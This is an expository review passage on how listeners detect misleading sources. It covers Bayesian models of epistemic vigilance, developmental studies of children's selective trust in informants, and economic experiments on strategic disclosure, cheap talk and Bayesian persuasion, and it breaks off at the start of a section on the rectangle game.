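Advisers who recommend bad products are saying something false, but a source can mislead just as well by selecting facts. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a randomised experiment and found that falsehoods were no more persuasive. Checking each claim doesn't protect a listener against selective facts, so the listener has to consider what else the source could have said.

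Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) model a listener who does this in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. An investigator who wanted to inform would have mentioned the majority. A listener who suspects promotion can reason as many judges in the Stick Contest did, and infer from "some" that the investigator had no better result to report.

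In simulations by Fang and colleagues, credulous listeners, who assumed that the speaker meant to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners, who allowed for bias, took longer but came closer to the truth, even when the speaker cared only about persuasion. The researchers attribute this robustness to the vigilant listeners' reasoning about the alternatives the speaker did not choose.

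Vigilance slows learning. Suppose the earlier treatment's success rate is equally likely to be 70% or 30%, and each month an investigator treats three patients and truthfully describes one. A promoter describes a success whenever there is one, while any other investigator picks a patient at random. A credulous listener, who assumes the picks are random, is more than 95% sure of the higher rate after four successes in a row. A vigilant listener, who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the investigator is a promoter, needs eight in a row to be that sure.

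The extra four months give the vigilant listener limited protection. If the treatment is the poor one, a promoter can still report four successes in a row 19% of the time, compared with 0.8% for random picks. After such a report, the credulous listener would be 97% sure of the wrong answer and the vigilant one 85% sure.

These results are about ideal listeners. In 2026, Fang, Guan and colleagues studied how speakers mislead with selective truths and how listeners fail to notice.

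### When a message makes its source suspect

In the models so far, the learner has a list of possible motives. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, ask what a learner's beliefs look like if all they have is a suspicion that the stated process may not be the real one. The learner hears that signals come from a process σ, which gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world. They trust this with probability τ, and otherwise suppose that the signals come from some other process ρ. On receiving a signal, they apply Bayes' rule with the mixture

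τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

The customer in the commission example is doing this. There, τ = 0.6, σ is an adviser who recommends only good products, and ρ is an adviser who recommends everything.

Noor and Yang show that a distrustful learner reacts to how surprising a message is, as well as to its likelihood ratio. They give the example of a text message asking for money. A relative sends one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not, while for an acquaintance the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Both messages have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of real need, so a fully trusting reader would respond to them identically. But a scammer always asks, so the request from the acquaintance is much stronger evidence of a scam.

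If the reader allows a 1% chance that any such text comes from a scammer and starts with even odds that the supposed sender is in need, the relative's message remains almost as strong as evidence, with a ratio of 1.97. The acquaintance's message has a ratio of 1.01. The reader's confidence that the acquaintance wrote it falls from 99% to about 1.5%, because acquaintances make such requests so rarely that a scam is a much more likely explanation.

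This distinguishes distrust from discounting every message by a fixed fraction. Halving the weight of both messages on the logarithmic scale would reduce both ratios to 1.41. Noor and Yang prove that if a learner violates only one of their conditions for Bayesian updating, the condition that equal likelihood ratios must have equal effects, then the learner's beliefs must follow the mixture formula. Researchers can use this result to tell a distrustful Bayesian from someone who merely handles evidence badly, because the best-known models of faulty updating satisfy that condition. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as though they weren't completely confident in the process described to them.

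The formula also produces something like confirmation bias. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time, but a learner gives even odds that it is tossing a coin. The learner is already 90% sure of some hypothesis. A report that supports the hypothesis raises their trust in the source from 50% to 62%, and a report against it lowers their trust to 26%. Because they discount reports against the hypothesis more heavily, their belief in it after one report averages about 93%, even if their original 90% was well founded. If they were certain that the source was right 90% of the time, their belief would average 90%.

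Noor and Yang hold τ and ρ fixed while σ varies. This is reasonable when the learner suspects noise or scams, but less so when a source chooses what to announce about its own methods. The announcement is then evidence about the source's honesty, and should change how much the learner trusts the source.

### Sources that imitate honest ones

Joint inference works because different types of source tend to say different things, so a deceiver has good reason to sound like an honest source. The simplest method is to surround a false claim with accurate ones. *Dressing up disinformation* (2026) reports experiments in which this kind of context affected how people judged the false claim, even when they could earn money for being accurate. The results fit a Bayesian account in which belief depends on the source's credibility. They may also reflect a habit of resolving conflicts between source and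 claim in whichever way changes existing beliefs least.

A source can also speak against its own apparent interest. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) analyses a banker who, over lunch, contradicts the image that the bank had projected. A naive listener believes the banker's new claims because they contradict that image. A strategic listener reasons that the banker sacrificed something by contradicting it, and so must have a great deal to gain from being believed.

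Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, show that listeners can go on disagreeing about the facts after infinitely many messages if a bad source imitates a good one. The bad source wants listeners to take the wrong action, and sends messages that a good source would plausibly send if the facts were different.

The invented investigator can do the same with true reports. Suppose the treatment works in 30% of patients and the investigator treats four a month. At least one patient recovers in 76% of months, so the investigator can arrange to report a success in exactly 70% of months, at random. The record will look just like a random selection of patients given a treatment that works 70% of the time. An investigator who wanted to discredit a good treatment could select failures in the same way.

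If that imitator is the only alternative to an honest investigator, a long record with 70% successes could come from an honest source with a good treatment or a deceptive source with a poor one. Both explanations predict the record equally well, so the learner has to rely on their priors. If two readers start with even odds that the treatment is good, the one who gave the investigator an 80% chance of honesty ends up 80% sure that it is, and the one who gave 40% ends up 40% sure. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) shows more generally that Bayesian learners with different initial views of their sources can move further apart on the same evidence. Seeing the results of all four patients for a few months would bring the two readers together, but another decade of reports from this investigator would not.

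## How children learn to distrust a misleading informant

Young children have to take other people's word for the names of things, what happened in the past, and anything too small or distant to see. They also know little, so they have few facts to check a new source against. Psychologists who study how children decide whom to believe usually call the source an informant, and their standard procedure is the selective-trust experiment.

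A child watches one informant name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly, calling a ball a dog or a shoe a truck. The experimenter then shows the child an object they have never seen, such as a lemon juicer, and asks which informant they would like to ask about it. Each informant gives the object a different made-up name, and the experimenter asks the child what it is called.

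### One error or many

Koenig, Clément and Harris tested this with three- and four-year-olds in *Trust in Testimony* (2004). Children who could consistently say which informant had been reliable or unreliable went on to prefer the reliable informant's new names. The others showed no preference. In a follow-up by Koenig and Harris, only the four-year-olds preferred an accurate informant to an inaccurate one, but both ages preferred an accurate informant to one who admitted not knowing the names.

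Outside the laboratory, few people are always right or always wrong, so Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, varied how many of four familiar objects each informant named correctly. In their first experiment, 41 children each saw three pairs of informants. The table shows how often the children accepted a new name from the more accurate informant in each pair. Guessing would give 50%.

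| Accuracy of the two informants | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

The three-year-olds seemed to trust only an informant who had never been wrong. When both informants had made mistakes, some of these children complained that neither was very good at answering. The four-year-olds might have been counting errors, or they might have followed two simple rules, trusting anyone who was always right and distrusting anyone who was always wrong. A second experiment, with 57 children, included a pair in which one informant was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, so neither rule applied. Four-year-olds still tended to accept the names given by the more accurate informant, though they were no more likely to choose to ask that informant than the other.

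The evidence that three-year-olds reject anyone who makes a single error is weaker than the table suggests. When choosing whom to ask, they picked the better informant 61% of the time when the two informants were 75% and 0% accurate, and 65% of the time when they were 100% and 25% accurate. Only the second figure was reliably above chance, but the figures hardly differ, and a test across all the conditions found no reliable difference in how three- and four-year-olds responded to them. A safer conclusion is that four-year-olds are better at this task than three-year-olds.

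In the second experiment, when one informant was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, three-year-olds could often say which was better at answering, but this had no reliable effect on whom they asked or believed.

### Mistakes, meanness and lies

An adult who calls a ball a dog may be ignorant, joking or lying. A child in a selective-trust experiment doesn't need to know which, because preferring the other informant is sensible in every case. The difference matters when there is only one informant. A child who knows the informant is lying about which of two boxes holds a sweet can pick the other box, but can learn nothing from a guess.

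Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies of how children aged three to five respond to an informant's bad intentions. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred the claims of a benevolent informant to those of a malevolent one.

The second study tested whether children understood that a liar's claims were false. A puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and then pointed to a cup. At first, four-year-olds always chose that cup. After hearing that the puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time, according to Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*. Three-year-olds kept choosing the cup the puppet pointed to.

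In the third study, children heard that the informant meant to deceive them and had to infer that the message would be false. This ability began to appear around age four and improved over the next two years. Mascaro and Sperber give more precise ages in a later paper, *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* (2019). Three-year-olds believe an informant who they have heard always lies. Four-year-olds do not, but they still believe one who they have heard does not want to help them, and five-year-olds believe neither.

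Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman found a similar progression in *The Development of Distrust* (2011), in which children saw some informants help other people and some trick them. Three-year-olds took advice from helpers and tricksters alike. Four-year-olds were more sceptical but doubted both groups about equally, and only five-year-olds consistently preferred the helpers' advice. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (Pesch and Koenig, 2018) describes a related experiment in which the informant's intention did not always match the outcome. For example, someone who meant to help might give bad directions. Five- and six-year-olds relied more on the outcome when deciding whom to learn from, but considered the intention when judging what the person was like.

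At about five, children also begin to mistrust informants who gain if the child loses, such as opponents in a competitive game. Children who mistrust a rival do not necessarily deceive one. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, a 2020 study of a people in northern Namibia, reports this pattern.

### Why noticing ill will may not be enough

Three-year-olds prefer a kind informant to a mean one, yet they follow the directions of an informant described as a liar and choose an empty cup. This may be partly because the tasks require different amounts of reasoning. With two informants, a child can side with the nicer one. With a single mean informant, the child has to infer that the informant wants them to fail, that the informant will therefore say something false, and that the sweet must be in the other place. Children who are warned that the informant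 always lies don't have to work out from the informant's intentions that the statement will be false, which would explain why they can use this warning about a year before they can use one about intentions. Mascaro and Sperber accordingly treat preferring benevolent informants, understanding that lies are false and understanding that liars mean to deceive as separate abilities.

A second explanation is that young children expect communication to be helpful. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, argue that this trust supports verbal communication but leaves preschoolers oblivious to deception. It also helps children learn language. A child who hears "look at this gorgeous sobralia" can learn the flower's name only by assuming that the speaker means to name it correctly.

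*Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal, Croft and colleagues, 2010) examined how general this trust is. An experimenter misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was, either by telling them the wrong place or by putting an arrow on the wrong place. All the children searched there at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to search in the other place, while those who heard the false statement continued to believe it.

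The children who learned to avoid the arrow may have come to distrust the informant, or they may have decided that the arrow meant "empty". In 2019, Mascaro and Sperber tested which of these happens. They told 25 three- and four-year-olds that a puppet was mean and did not want them to find a woollen pompom. The puppet then marked the empty one of two boxes with a paper square, ten times in a row. In the first two rounds, before the children had seen where the pompom really was, they chose the marked box 62% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. By the last two rounds, they chose it 16% of the time.

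A nice puppet then took over and used the same paper square as a marker. The children were told that this puppet did want them to find the pompom. If they had been distrusting the mean puppet, they should now have followed the marker, but they chose the marked box only 20% of the time. A separate group of 12 children who had met only the nice puppet chose the marked box 62.5% of the time. A second study that used an arrow instead of the paper square had a similar result.

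Mascaro and Sperber conclude that the children kept trusting the mean puppet and changed their minds about what the marker meant. The results show that avoiding a signal isn't proof of distrust. They are weaker evidence that the children trusted the puppet, because a child who ignored the puppets and learned only that marked boxes were empty would have made the same choices.

Children may also use what they know about a person's intentions for some decisions and not others. Pesch and Koenig had an experimenter offer 75 three- and four-year-olds better art supplies if they waited. She brought the supplies to one group, came back empty-handed to a second, and told a third that she was keeping the best ones for herself. She then offered each child one marshmallow, or two if they waited for her to return.

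Children she had treated well waited an average of 734 seconds, compared with 535 for those she had disappointed and 394 for those who had heard her selfish announcement. They also favoured her more often when sharing coins between her and a stranger. But her behaviour did not affect how often children asked her where a hidden object was or believed her answer.

The children had evidently noticed how she behaved. They didn't necessarily miss a threat to their learning, because someone who keeps the best crayons may have no reason to lie about where a key is. A stricter test would use an informant who stood to gain from the child's error.

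### A model of knowledge and intent

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues propose that three- and four-year-olds reason about informants in the same way but start with different expectations. Their model is a version of joint inference about facts and sources, with separate variables for what the informant knows and what the informant wants:

P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

Here ℓ is the label the child hears, s is the correct label, k is whether the informant is knowledgeable, and h is whether the informant is trying to help or to hinder. A knowledgeable informant always believes the correct label, while an ignorant one believes a label at random. A helpful informant tends to choose the label that will lead the child to share their belief, and an unhelpful one tends to avoid that label. The child can't observe what the informant believes, so the model averages over the informant's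 possible beliefs.

A simplified case shows how a label changes what a child thinks of the informant. Suppose an object has four possible labels, helpful informants always say what they believe, and unhelpful ones always give one of the other three labels. The child initially thinks an informant has a 60% chance of being knowledgeable and, independently, a 60% chance of being helpful. The informant then names an object that the child already knows.

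| Type of informant | Probability beforehand | After a correct label | After a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 36% | 78% | 0% |
| Knowledgeable and unhelpful | 24% | 0% | 44% |
| Ignorant and helpful | 24% | 13% | 33% |
| Ignorant and unhelpful | 16% | 9% | 22% |

A wrong label lowers the probability that the informant is helpful from 60% to 33%, and the probability that the informant is knowledgeable from 60% to 44%. Helpfulness falls further because a helpful informant gives a wrong label only out of ignorance, while a knowledgeable informant who means to deceive always gives one. When the child doesn't know the object's name, a new informant's label has a 46% chance of being correct under the same calculation, compared with 25% for a random guess.

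The 60% figure for both expectations comes from Shafto and colleagues, who found that it best fit four-year-olds' behaviour. They compared the model with four sets of experiments: those by Pasquini and colleagues, the liar task, and two others. In one of these, children initially preferred their own teacher to a stranger, but switched if the teacher mislabelled familiar objects and the stranger did not. In the other, children sided with a majority of informants against a lone dissenter, which is sensible because ignorant or unhelpful people are unlikely to agree by chance. Across all four sets, the model's predictions correlated with four-year-olds' choices at .82, and versions that included only knowledge or only intent could not explain the whole pattern.

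The same joint model also reproduced the main results for three-year-olds, but with a stronger expectation of helpfulness, set at 90%. The model treats the strength of an expectation rather like a number of past encounters. At the four-year-olds' strength of 1, one certain instance of unhelpfulness would lower expected helpfulness from 60% to 30%. At the three-year-olds' strength of 3, the same instance would lower it only from 90% to about 68%. On this account, a three-year-old who hears that a puppet is a liar understands the warning but finds it hard to believe that the puppet isn't helping.

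This explanation is possible, but the model's fit does little to confirm it. Shafto and colleagues chose the higher strength to represent stronger assumptions, then searched for the best level of helpfulness. They also entered the liar warning by hand, reducing the four-year-olds' expected helpfulness to 10%, so the model unsurprisingly switched to the other cup. And because the model has only one variable for intent, it is not clear why it would predict that four-year-olds will act on "always lies" but not on "does not want to help", unless they find the first warning more convincing.

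Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that three-year-olds may not understand the word "liar". They support their own account with an experiment that included a neutral informant, who drew attention to objects without naming them. Four-year-olds preferred an accurate informant to the neutral one, but three-year-olds treated the two alike, as they might if they already assumed everyone was helpful.

### Do children need to reason about informants at all?

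The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that selective trust can arise from attention alone. When one informant calls a ball a ball and another calls it a dog, only the first informant's word matches what the child sees. The child may come to pay more attention to the first informant, and so remember that informant's new names better, without judging who is competent.

Some evidence from younger children fits this kind of account. Pasquini and colleagues separately tested whether children understood that people can hold false beliefs. The eighteen children who got every question wrong still performed above chance in the selective-trust tasks where one informant was always right. The philosophical paper *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (2025) likewise points out that the 2004 experiment by Koenig, Clément and Harris did not rule out unreflective association. Children could tell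 which informant had been wrong, but that doesn't prove they rejected the new name for that reason.

Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested the attention account by reversing the usual order. Forty-two five-year-olds first watched two women point to different unfamiliar objects, each claiming that hers was the only "Mido". The women then named familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. Any preference the children formed at this stage could not have affected how well they had attended to the earlier claims.

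When the experimenter then asked which object was the Mido, 69% of the children chose the one the reliable woman had pointed to. Of the 37 who chose a single object, 29 chose hers. When asked why, 16 of these 29 mentioned how reliable the women had been. But recordings of where the children looked showed no preference for the reliable woman.

This is good evidence that five-year-olds can revise their view of an earlier claim when they learn more about its source, and that many know why they are doing so. A later question, asked with the women out of sight, gave a similar figure of 74%, but it adds little because children who picked an object both times always picked the same one. The study tested only five-year-olds. In an earlier experiment with four-year-olds, half changed their answer after the first informant proved unreliable and a second gave the name to a different object. They may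 have been reasoning about the informants or choosing between the two objects at random. Three-year-olds may well rely on simpler cues and begin to reason about reliability later.

### Teachers who leave things out

An informant can also mislead a child without saying anything false. In a study by Gweon and colleagues (2014), a teacher demonstrated one function of a toy, implying that it had no others. Some children knew that it had several more. Six- and seven-year-olds rated this teacher lower than one who gave the same demonstration with a toy that had only one function. Six-year-olds also explored a new toy more widely if the teacher showing it had left out functions of an earlier toy.

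Children react similarly to misleading words. In another study, a mouse collected all the carrots, and five- and six-year-olds gave a smaller reward to a speaker who said it had collected "some carrots" than to one who said "all". With enough support in the task, even four-year-olds give lower ratings to a teacher who misleads by omission.

*The Quantity-Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) reviews this work and points out that the children already knew what the informant had left out. They could compare the toy with the demonstration, much as Turner's group compared the FDA's files with the journals. A child who had seen only the demonstration couldn't make that comparison. These experiments therefore test whether children recognise that a known omission is misleading, but not whether they would suspect an omission they didn't already know about.

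Bernard and colleagues studied what children do when they can't check what they are told. Children aged 4 to 11 heard two puppets explain made-up words. One puppet made only empty statements, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", which must be true. The other said things like "a dibleur is a bird", which could be false. A more specific claim can be wrong in more ways. If a dibleur turns out to be a bird with a black beak, "a dibleur is a bird" is still true, but "a dibleur is a bird with a very long yellow beak" is false. A child who wanted above all to avoid error should therefore prefer the puppet that makes empty statements.

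Children as young as four preferred to ask and believe an informative puppet over one that made empty statements, although they had no evidence that the informative puppet was accurate. About half of the 225 participants in this first study were in a control condition, where the informative puppet's claims were obviously wrong. Those children shifted their trust to the other puppet. In a second study, with 159 participants, children judged that informants who said more also knew more.

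A learner with no other grounds for choosing can reasonably prefer an informative source, since someone who says only what is certain to be true can't teach anything. But a deceiver can exploit this preference. A confident speaker who gives plenty of detail will look competent until the child catches an error, and one who misleads by carefully selecting facts may never make an error.

### Checking more after hearing errors

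In all these experiments, the child had to choose whom or what to believe, but children can sometimes check a claim instead. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, measured how much checking children do after hearing false statements.

In the first of two experiments, 60 children aged four to six used an electronic book about animals. Each of 12 statements came with an accurate picture, and the child judged whether the statement was right. Half the children got only true statements, while the other half got four plainly false ones among the 12, such as "zebras have red and green stripes".

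The next chapter was about invented aliens called zorpies. It stated that all zorpies had exactly three eyes under their glasses and showed 20 of them in dark glasses. The child could tap a zorpie to remove its glasses, and after each tap could accept the statement, reject it or check another zorpie. Every zorpie did have three eyes. Children who had heard only true statements about animals checked an average of 2.17 zorpies before deciding, while those who had heard some false ones checked 6.63.

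A few children who checked all or nearly all of the zorpies raised the second average, but the difference remained when Orticio and colleagues capped each child's count at eight. Suspicion also didn't make children reject the claim. Of the 60, 57 eventually and correctly judged it to be true.

The second experiment, with 62 children aged four to seven, varied the share of false statements from 0% to 80%. Each statement appeared as a separate search result with its own voice, so children could not blame the errors on a single speaker. They still checked more zorpies when more of the earlier statements had been false, and this effect was stronger in older children. The overall trend was modest (p = 0.041), with only 12 or 13 children at each level.

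Checking more zorpies would help if some of them broke the rule. If two of the 20 did, a child who checked two would find an exception 19% of the time, and one who checked seven would find one 59% of the time. Orticio and colleagues ran simulations using the numbers children had actually checked, and found that those who had heard errors would have discovered a false claim more often.

Orticio and colleagues suggest that protecting children from all misinformation may weaken their scepticism, and that some exposure to obvious nonsense could prepare them for subtler falsehoods. Their experiments support only part of this. Children encountered the new claim immediately after the errors, in the same game, so the results don't show that the effect lasts or carries over to other sources. The studies were not preregistered, and the experimenters knew which statements each child had heard. Checking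 was also unusually easy, since the evidence was on the screen and the child could trust it. In another study, preschoolers rarely looked for more data when what they heard conflicted with what they had seen.

The animal errors were also easy to detect, because the pictures contradicted them. Orticio and colleagues expect that children would probably not check more after errors they can't detect. The same should apply to selective truth, which contains no errors.

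## Strategic disclosure and how well adults see through it

Adults often deal with curators who expect suspicion and plan for it. A drug company, for example, knows that doctors doubt its claims and can account for this when choosing which trials to publish. Economists study this as a game between a sender, who holds the evidence, and a receiver, who acts on whatever the sender shows. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone. In equilibrium the receiver knows the sender's selection rule, so the theory describes the most a learner could extract from a biased source. Experiments measure how far real people fall short of that limit.

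### When silence gives everything away

Suppose an inspector has given every restaurant in a town a hygiene grade of A, B, C or D, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and all four grades are equally common. Owners can post their certificates or withhold them, but they can't forge them. Diners pay according to the grade they expect.

If no owner posted a certificate, diners would expect the average, 2.5. Owners with an A or a B would do better by posting. Once they do, an empty window can only mean a C or a D, which average 1.5, so owners with a C gain by posting too. Diners then read an empty window as a D, and owners with a D gain nothing by hiding their grade.

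This is called unravelling, and the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. The diners end up knowing every grade, even though every owner would have liked them to assume an A. But the argument assumes that diners trust the certificates, know that every owner has one, and draw the right conclusion from a window without one.

In 1985 Ronald Dye worked out what happens when some senders have no evidence to show. Suppose the inspector has visited only half of the restaurants, and an owner can't prove that no visit took place. An empty window may now mean only that the inspector never came. In equilibrium, owners with an A or a B still post their grades, while owners with a C or a D leave their windows empty. Diners correctly expect restaurants with empty windows to average 2.17 points, which is more than a C or a D is worth but less than the 2.5 average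 for uninspected restaurants. If the inspector had missed only a fifth of the restaurants, the average behind an empty window would be 1.75, and owners with a C would post again.

Credulous diners protect bad restaurants in much the same way. If three quarters of diners assume that an unposted grade is average, an owner with a C does better by not posting it, no matter how sceptical the other quarter are.

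### Cheap talk and well-chosen tests

Without certificates, an owner who claims to have an A tells diners nothing, because an owner with a D would make the same claim. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much unverifiable talk, or "cheap talk", can convey when the speaker's and listener's interests partly agree.

Suppose a drug company's representative knows the best dose for a patient, and the doctor knows only that it lies between 0 and 100 mg, with every dose equally likely. The doctor wants to prescribe the best dose, but the representative wants the doctor to prescribe 10 mg more. If the doctor believed exact figures, the representative would add 10 to each. If the doctor subtracted 10 to correct for this, the representative would add 20. The representative therefore can't credibly give an exact figure, but can credibly say whether the best dose is below or above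 30 mg. The doctor then prescribes the middle of the range, 15 or 65 mg. If both parties mind overshooting and undershooting equally, the representative has no reason to lie, because they prefer 15 when the best dose is below 30 and 65 when it is above. At exactly 30, they want 40, which is equally far from both. If the representative wanted 25 mg extra or more, nothing they said about the dose would be credible.

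In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's theory of "Bayesian persuasion" (2011), the sender cannot lie or hide anything. The sender chooses a test before knowing how it will turn out and must publish the result. Suppose 30% of new drugs work, and a regulator approves any drug that is at least 50% likely to work. A perfect trial would get 30% of drugs approved. The company instead designs a trial that every working drug passes, along with three in seven of the useless ones. Now 60% of drugs pass, and exactly half of those work, so the regulator approves every drug that passes. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same arithmetic in their own example, in which a prosecutor decides how to investigate a suspect.

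The regulator knows how the company designed the trial and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but still approves twice as many drugs as it would after a perfect trial. More suspicion wouldn't help, because the regulator isn't making an error. It would have to demand a better trial. Bayes' rule does limit the company, because the regulator's probabilities after a pass and after a fail must average out to the original 30%. As a result, no trial can get more than 60% of drugs approved.

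### Hidden evidence against selected evidence

A restaurant has one grade to show or hide, but most curators, such as newspapers, have more evidence than they could show. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University.

In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. The yellow urn had these percentages in reverse. The sender saw the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then stated how likely it was that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate answers, and senders earned more for higher answers, whatever the colour. K was either 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50, giving six treatments.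 When N equalled K, senders could hide balls but had no extra ones to choose from. Both players knew N and K. They played 30 rounds with changing partners, and after each round they saw the colour of the urn and every ball the sender had drawn.

If senders always show their highest letters, the best possible message loses most of its force as N grows. Bayes' rule gives these values:

| Balls the sender drew | Chance of red after one A (K = 1) | Chance of red after three As (K = 3) |
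|---|---|---|
| Same as K | 82% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 93% |
| 50 | 50% | 53% |

The meaning of a poor message changes even more. If a B was the only ball drawn, it slightly favours red (56%). If it was the best of ten, the chance of red is below 1%, because ten draws from a red urn almost always include an A. In theory, selection can therefore make messages more informative. With K at 3, the predicted correlation between the colour of the urn and the receiver's answer rises from 0.70 to 0.85 as N goes from 3 to 10, then drops to about 0.2 when N is 50.

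The senders behaved largely as the theory predicts. When they could show all their balls (N = K), they showed only about two thirds of them, so unravelling failed. When they had more balls than they could show, they showed nearly as many as allowed and picked the best. In the last 15 rounds, which Farina and colleagues analysed, 56% of senders followed the predicted strategy at least 80% of the time.

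A minority of senders gave up money to avoid misleading anyone. When the urn was red they showed their best balls, but when it was yellow they often showed their worst. With K = 3 and N = 50, these "deception-averse" senders made up 17% of all senders and earned 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who followed the theory. Because of them, messages were usually more informative than predicted, especially with 50 balls. Cheap-talk experiments have similarly found that senders tell more of the truth than theory predicts and that receivers trust them too much.

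Receivers understood that selection mattered. When they saw a single A, they put the chance of red at 82% if it was the only ball drawn, exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and at 64% if it was the best of 50. The table gives 50% for the second case, but deception-averse senders made an A somewhat stronger evidence of red than that. A fairer standard is the best estimate a receiver could have made given how senders actually behaved. By that standard, receivers' estimates were 10 to 15 points too high when senders showed nothing, and 5 to 12 points too high when senders showed a selection. When nobody had selected the evidence, their estimates were 5 points too high if K was 1 and about right if K was 3.

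People misread hidden evidence and selected evidence about equally badly. Selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. With K at 3 and N at 50, a perfect reader of the senders' messages could have achieved a correlation of 0.39 with the truth, but the receivers achieved only 0.15.

Part of this error arose because receivers reacted too weakly to the letters themselves, not because they ignored selection. With K at 1, one extra letter grade raised their answers by 15 points when it should have raised them by 19, and someone who avoids extreme answers will look too optimistic whenever the right answer is very low. But when Farina and colleagues compared messages with the same letters, the error was still larger in the treatments with selection. Receivers made between 64% and 80% of the downward adjustment that selection warranted.

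Requiring disclosure is a common remedy for hidden evidence. When Farina and colleagues simulated such a rule for the one-ball treatment, the correlation between answers and truth stayed at 0.32, or rose to 0.34 if receivers also began reading the evidence correctly. The gain was small partly because the rule stopped deception-averse senders from hiding a misleading A. A disclosure rule would do almost nothing where senders had many balls to choose from, because they were already showing as many as they could. Letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when they had ten, but did not help much when they had 50.

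Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, found a similar split in a game where a researcher can manipulate how a sample is chosen to win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved as the theory predicts, while the evaluators deviated from it significantly, though they mostly responded in the right direction when conditions changed.

### Taking silence and unseen data at face value

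*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a simpler game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Senders also predicted what receivers would do and were right on average, so they had good reason to hide a poor result, like the restaurant owner with a C.

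Feedback may help less than this suggests. Farina and colleagues gave full feedback after every round, but their receivers still overrated silence by 10 to 15 points in the second half of the game. Field studies of restaurant hygiene cards and food labels have also found that businesses hide more than the unravelling argument predicts.

An average error of this size could mean that everyone partly corrects for selection, or that some people correct fully and others not at all. Individual answers can help distinguish the two. Suppose a website has six estimates of a house's value, each equally likely to be anywhere from $50,000 to $150,000, and publishes only those above $100,000. A buyer who knows all this sees three estimates, which average $130,000. The three missing ones must average about $75,000, so the buyer should expect an overall average of about $102,500. Someone who ignores the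 missing estimates will answer exactly $130,000, and someone who only half corrects will answer about $116,000.

In Enke's experiments on problems of this kind, reported in *What You See Is All There Is* (2017), some participants corrected fully for selection, but many stated exactly the belief that follows from ignoring everything they hadn't seen. The 2020 version describes ignoring unseen data as a simple rule that a substantial fraction of participants follow, and applies it to news sources that choose stories to suit what their audience already believes. Enke's *Complexity, Mental Frames, and Neglect* (2017) reports that these participants calculated deliberately and confidently, and that the problem's complexity caused them to leave the unseen data out of the calculation.

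Consistent with this, Farina and colleagues could reproduce the pattern of errors in their results by assuming that some receivers reason perfectly and the rest take both silence and selected evidence at face value. If this is right, receivers make two thirds of the correction on average, but hardly any individual receiver corrects by that amount.

Some people may also struggle with a later step in the reasoning. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, told participants that one of two processes had produced a signal, and gave them the correct conclusion under each. Participants only had to weight the two conclusions by how likely each process was, given the signal. Only 8% of answers matched Bayes' rule. A third adopted the conclusion of the process that fitted the signal best, and 18% weighted the processes as though the signal gave no evidence about which one had produced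 it.

Neither shortcut always makes people too trusting. In the ten-patient example, where a promoter and a random pick were equally likely, Bayes' rule gave a 68% chance of the better treatment after three successes. Using only the better-fitting explanation, the promoter, gives 62%, while weighting both explanations equally gives 77%.

However, the shortcuts remove the limit on Kamenica and Gentzkow's company. In some tasks, Aina and Schneider asked people about both possible signals, and in half of these cases both answers were above the starting probability or both were below it. Someone who reasons like this can become more confident in a drug whether it passes or fails the trial, if the company supplies a suitable explanation for each result.

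### A misleading source that cannot lie

Receivers in the urn game only had to lower their estimate. Sometimes a learner must work out what a misleading source would do to know which way to adjust. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) studied this in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* with the rectangle game, in which a learner guesses the size and position of a hidden rectangle from points that a provider reveals. The provider truthfully labels each point as inside or outside it.

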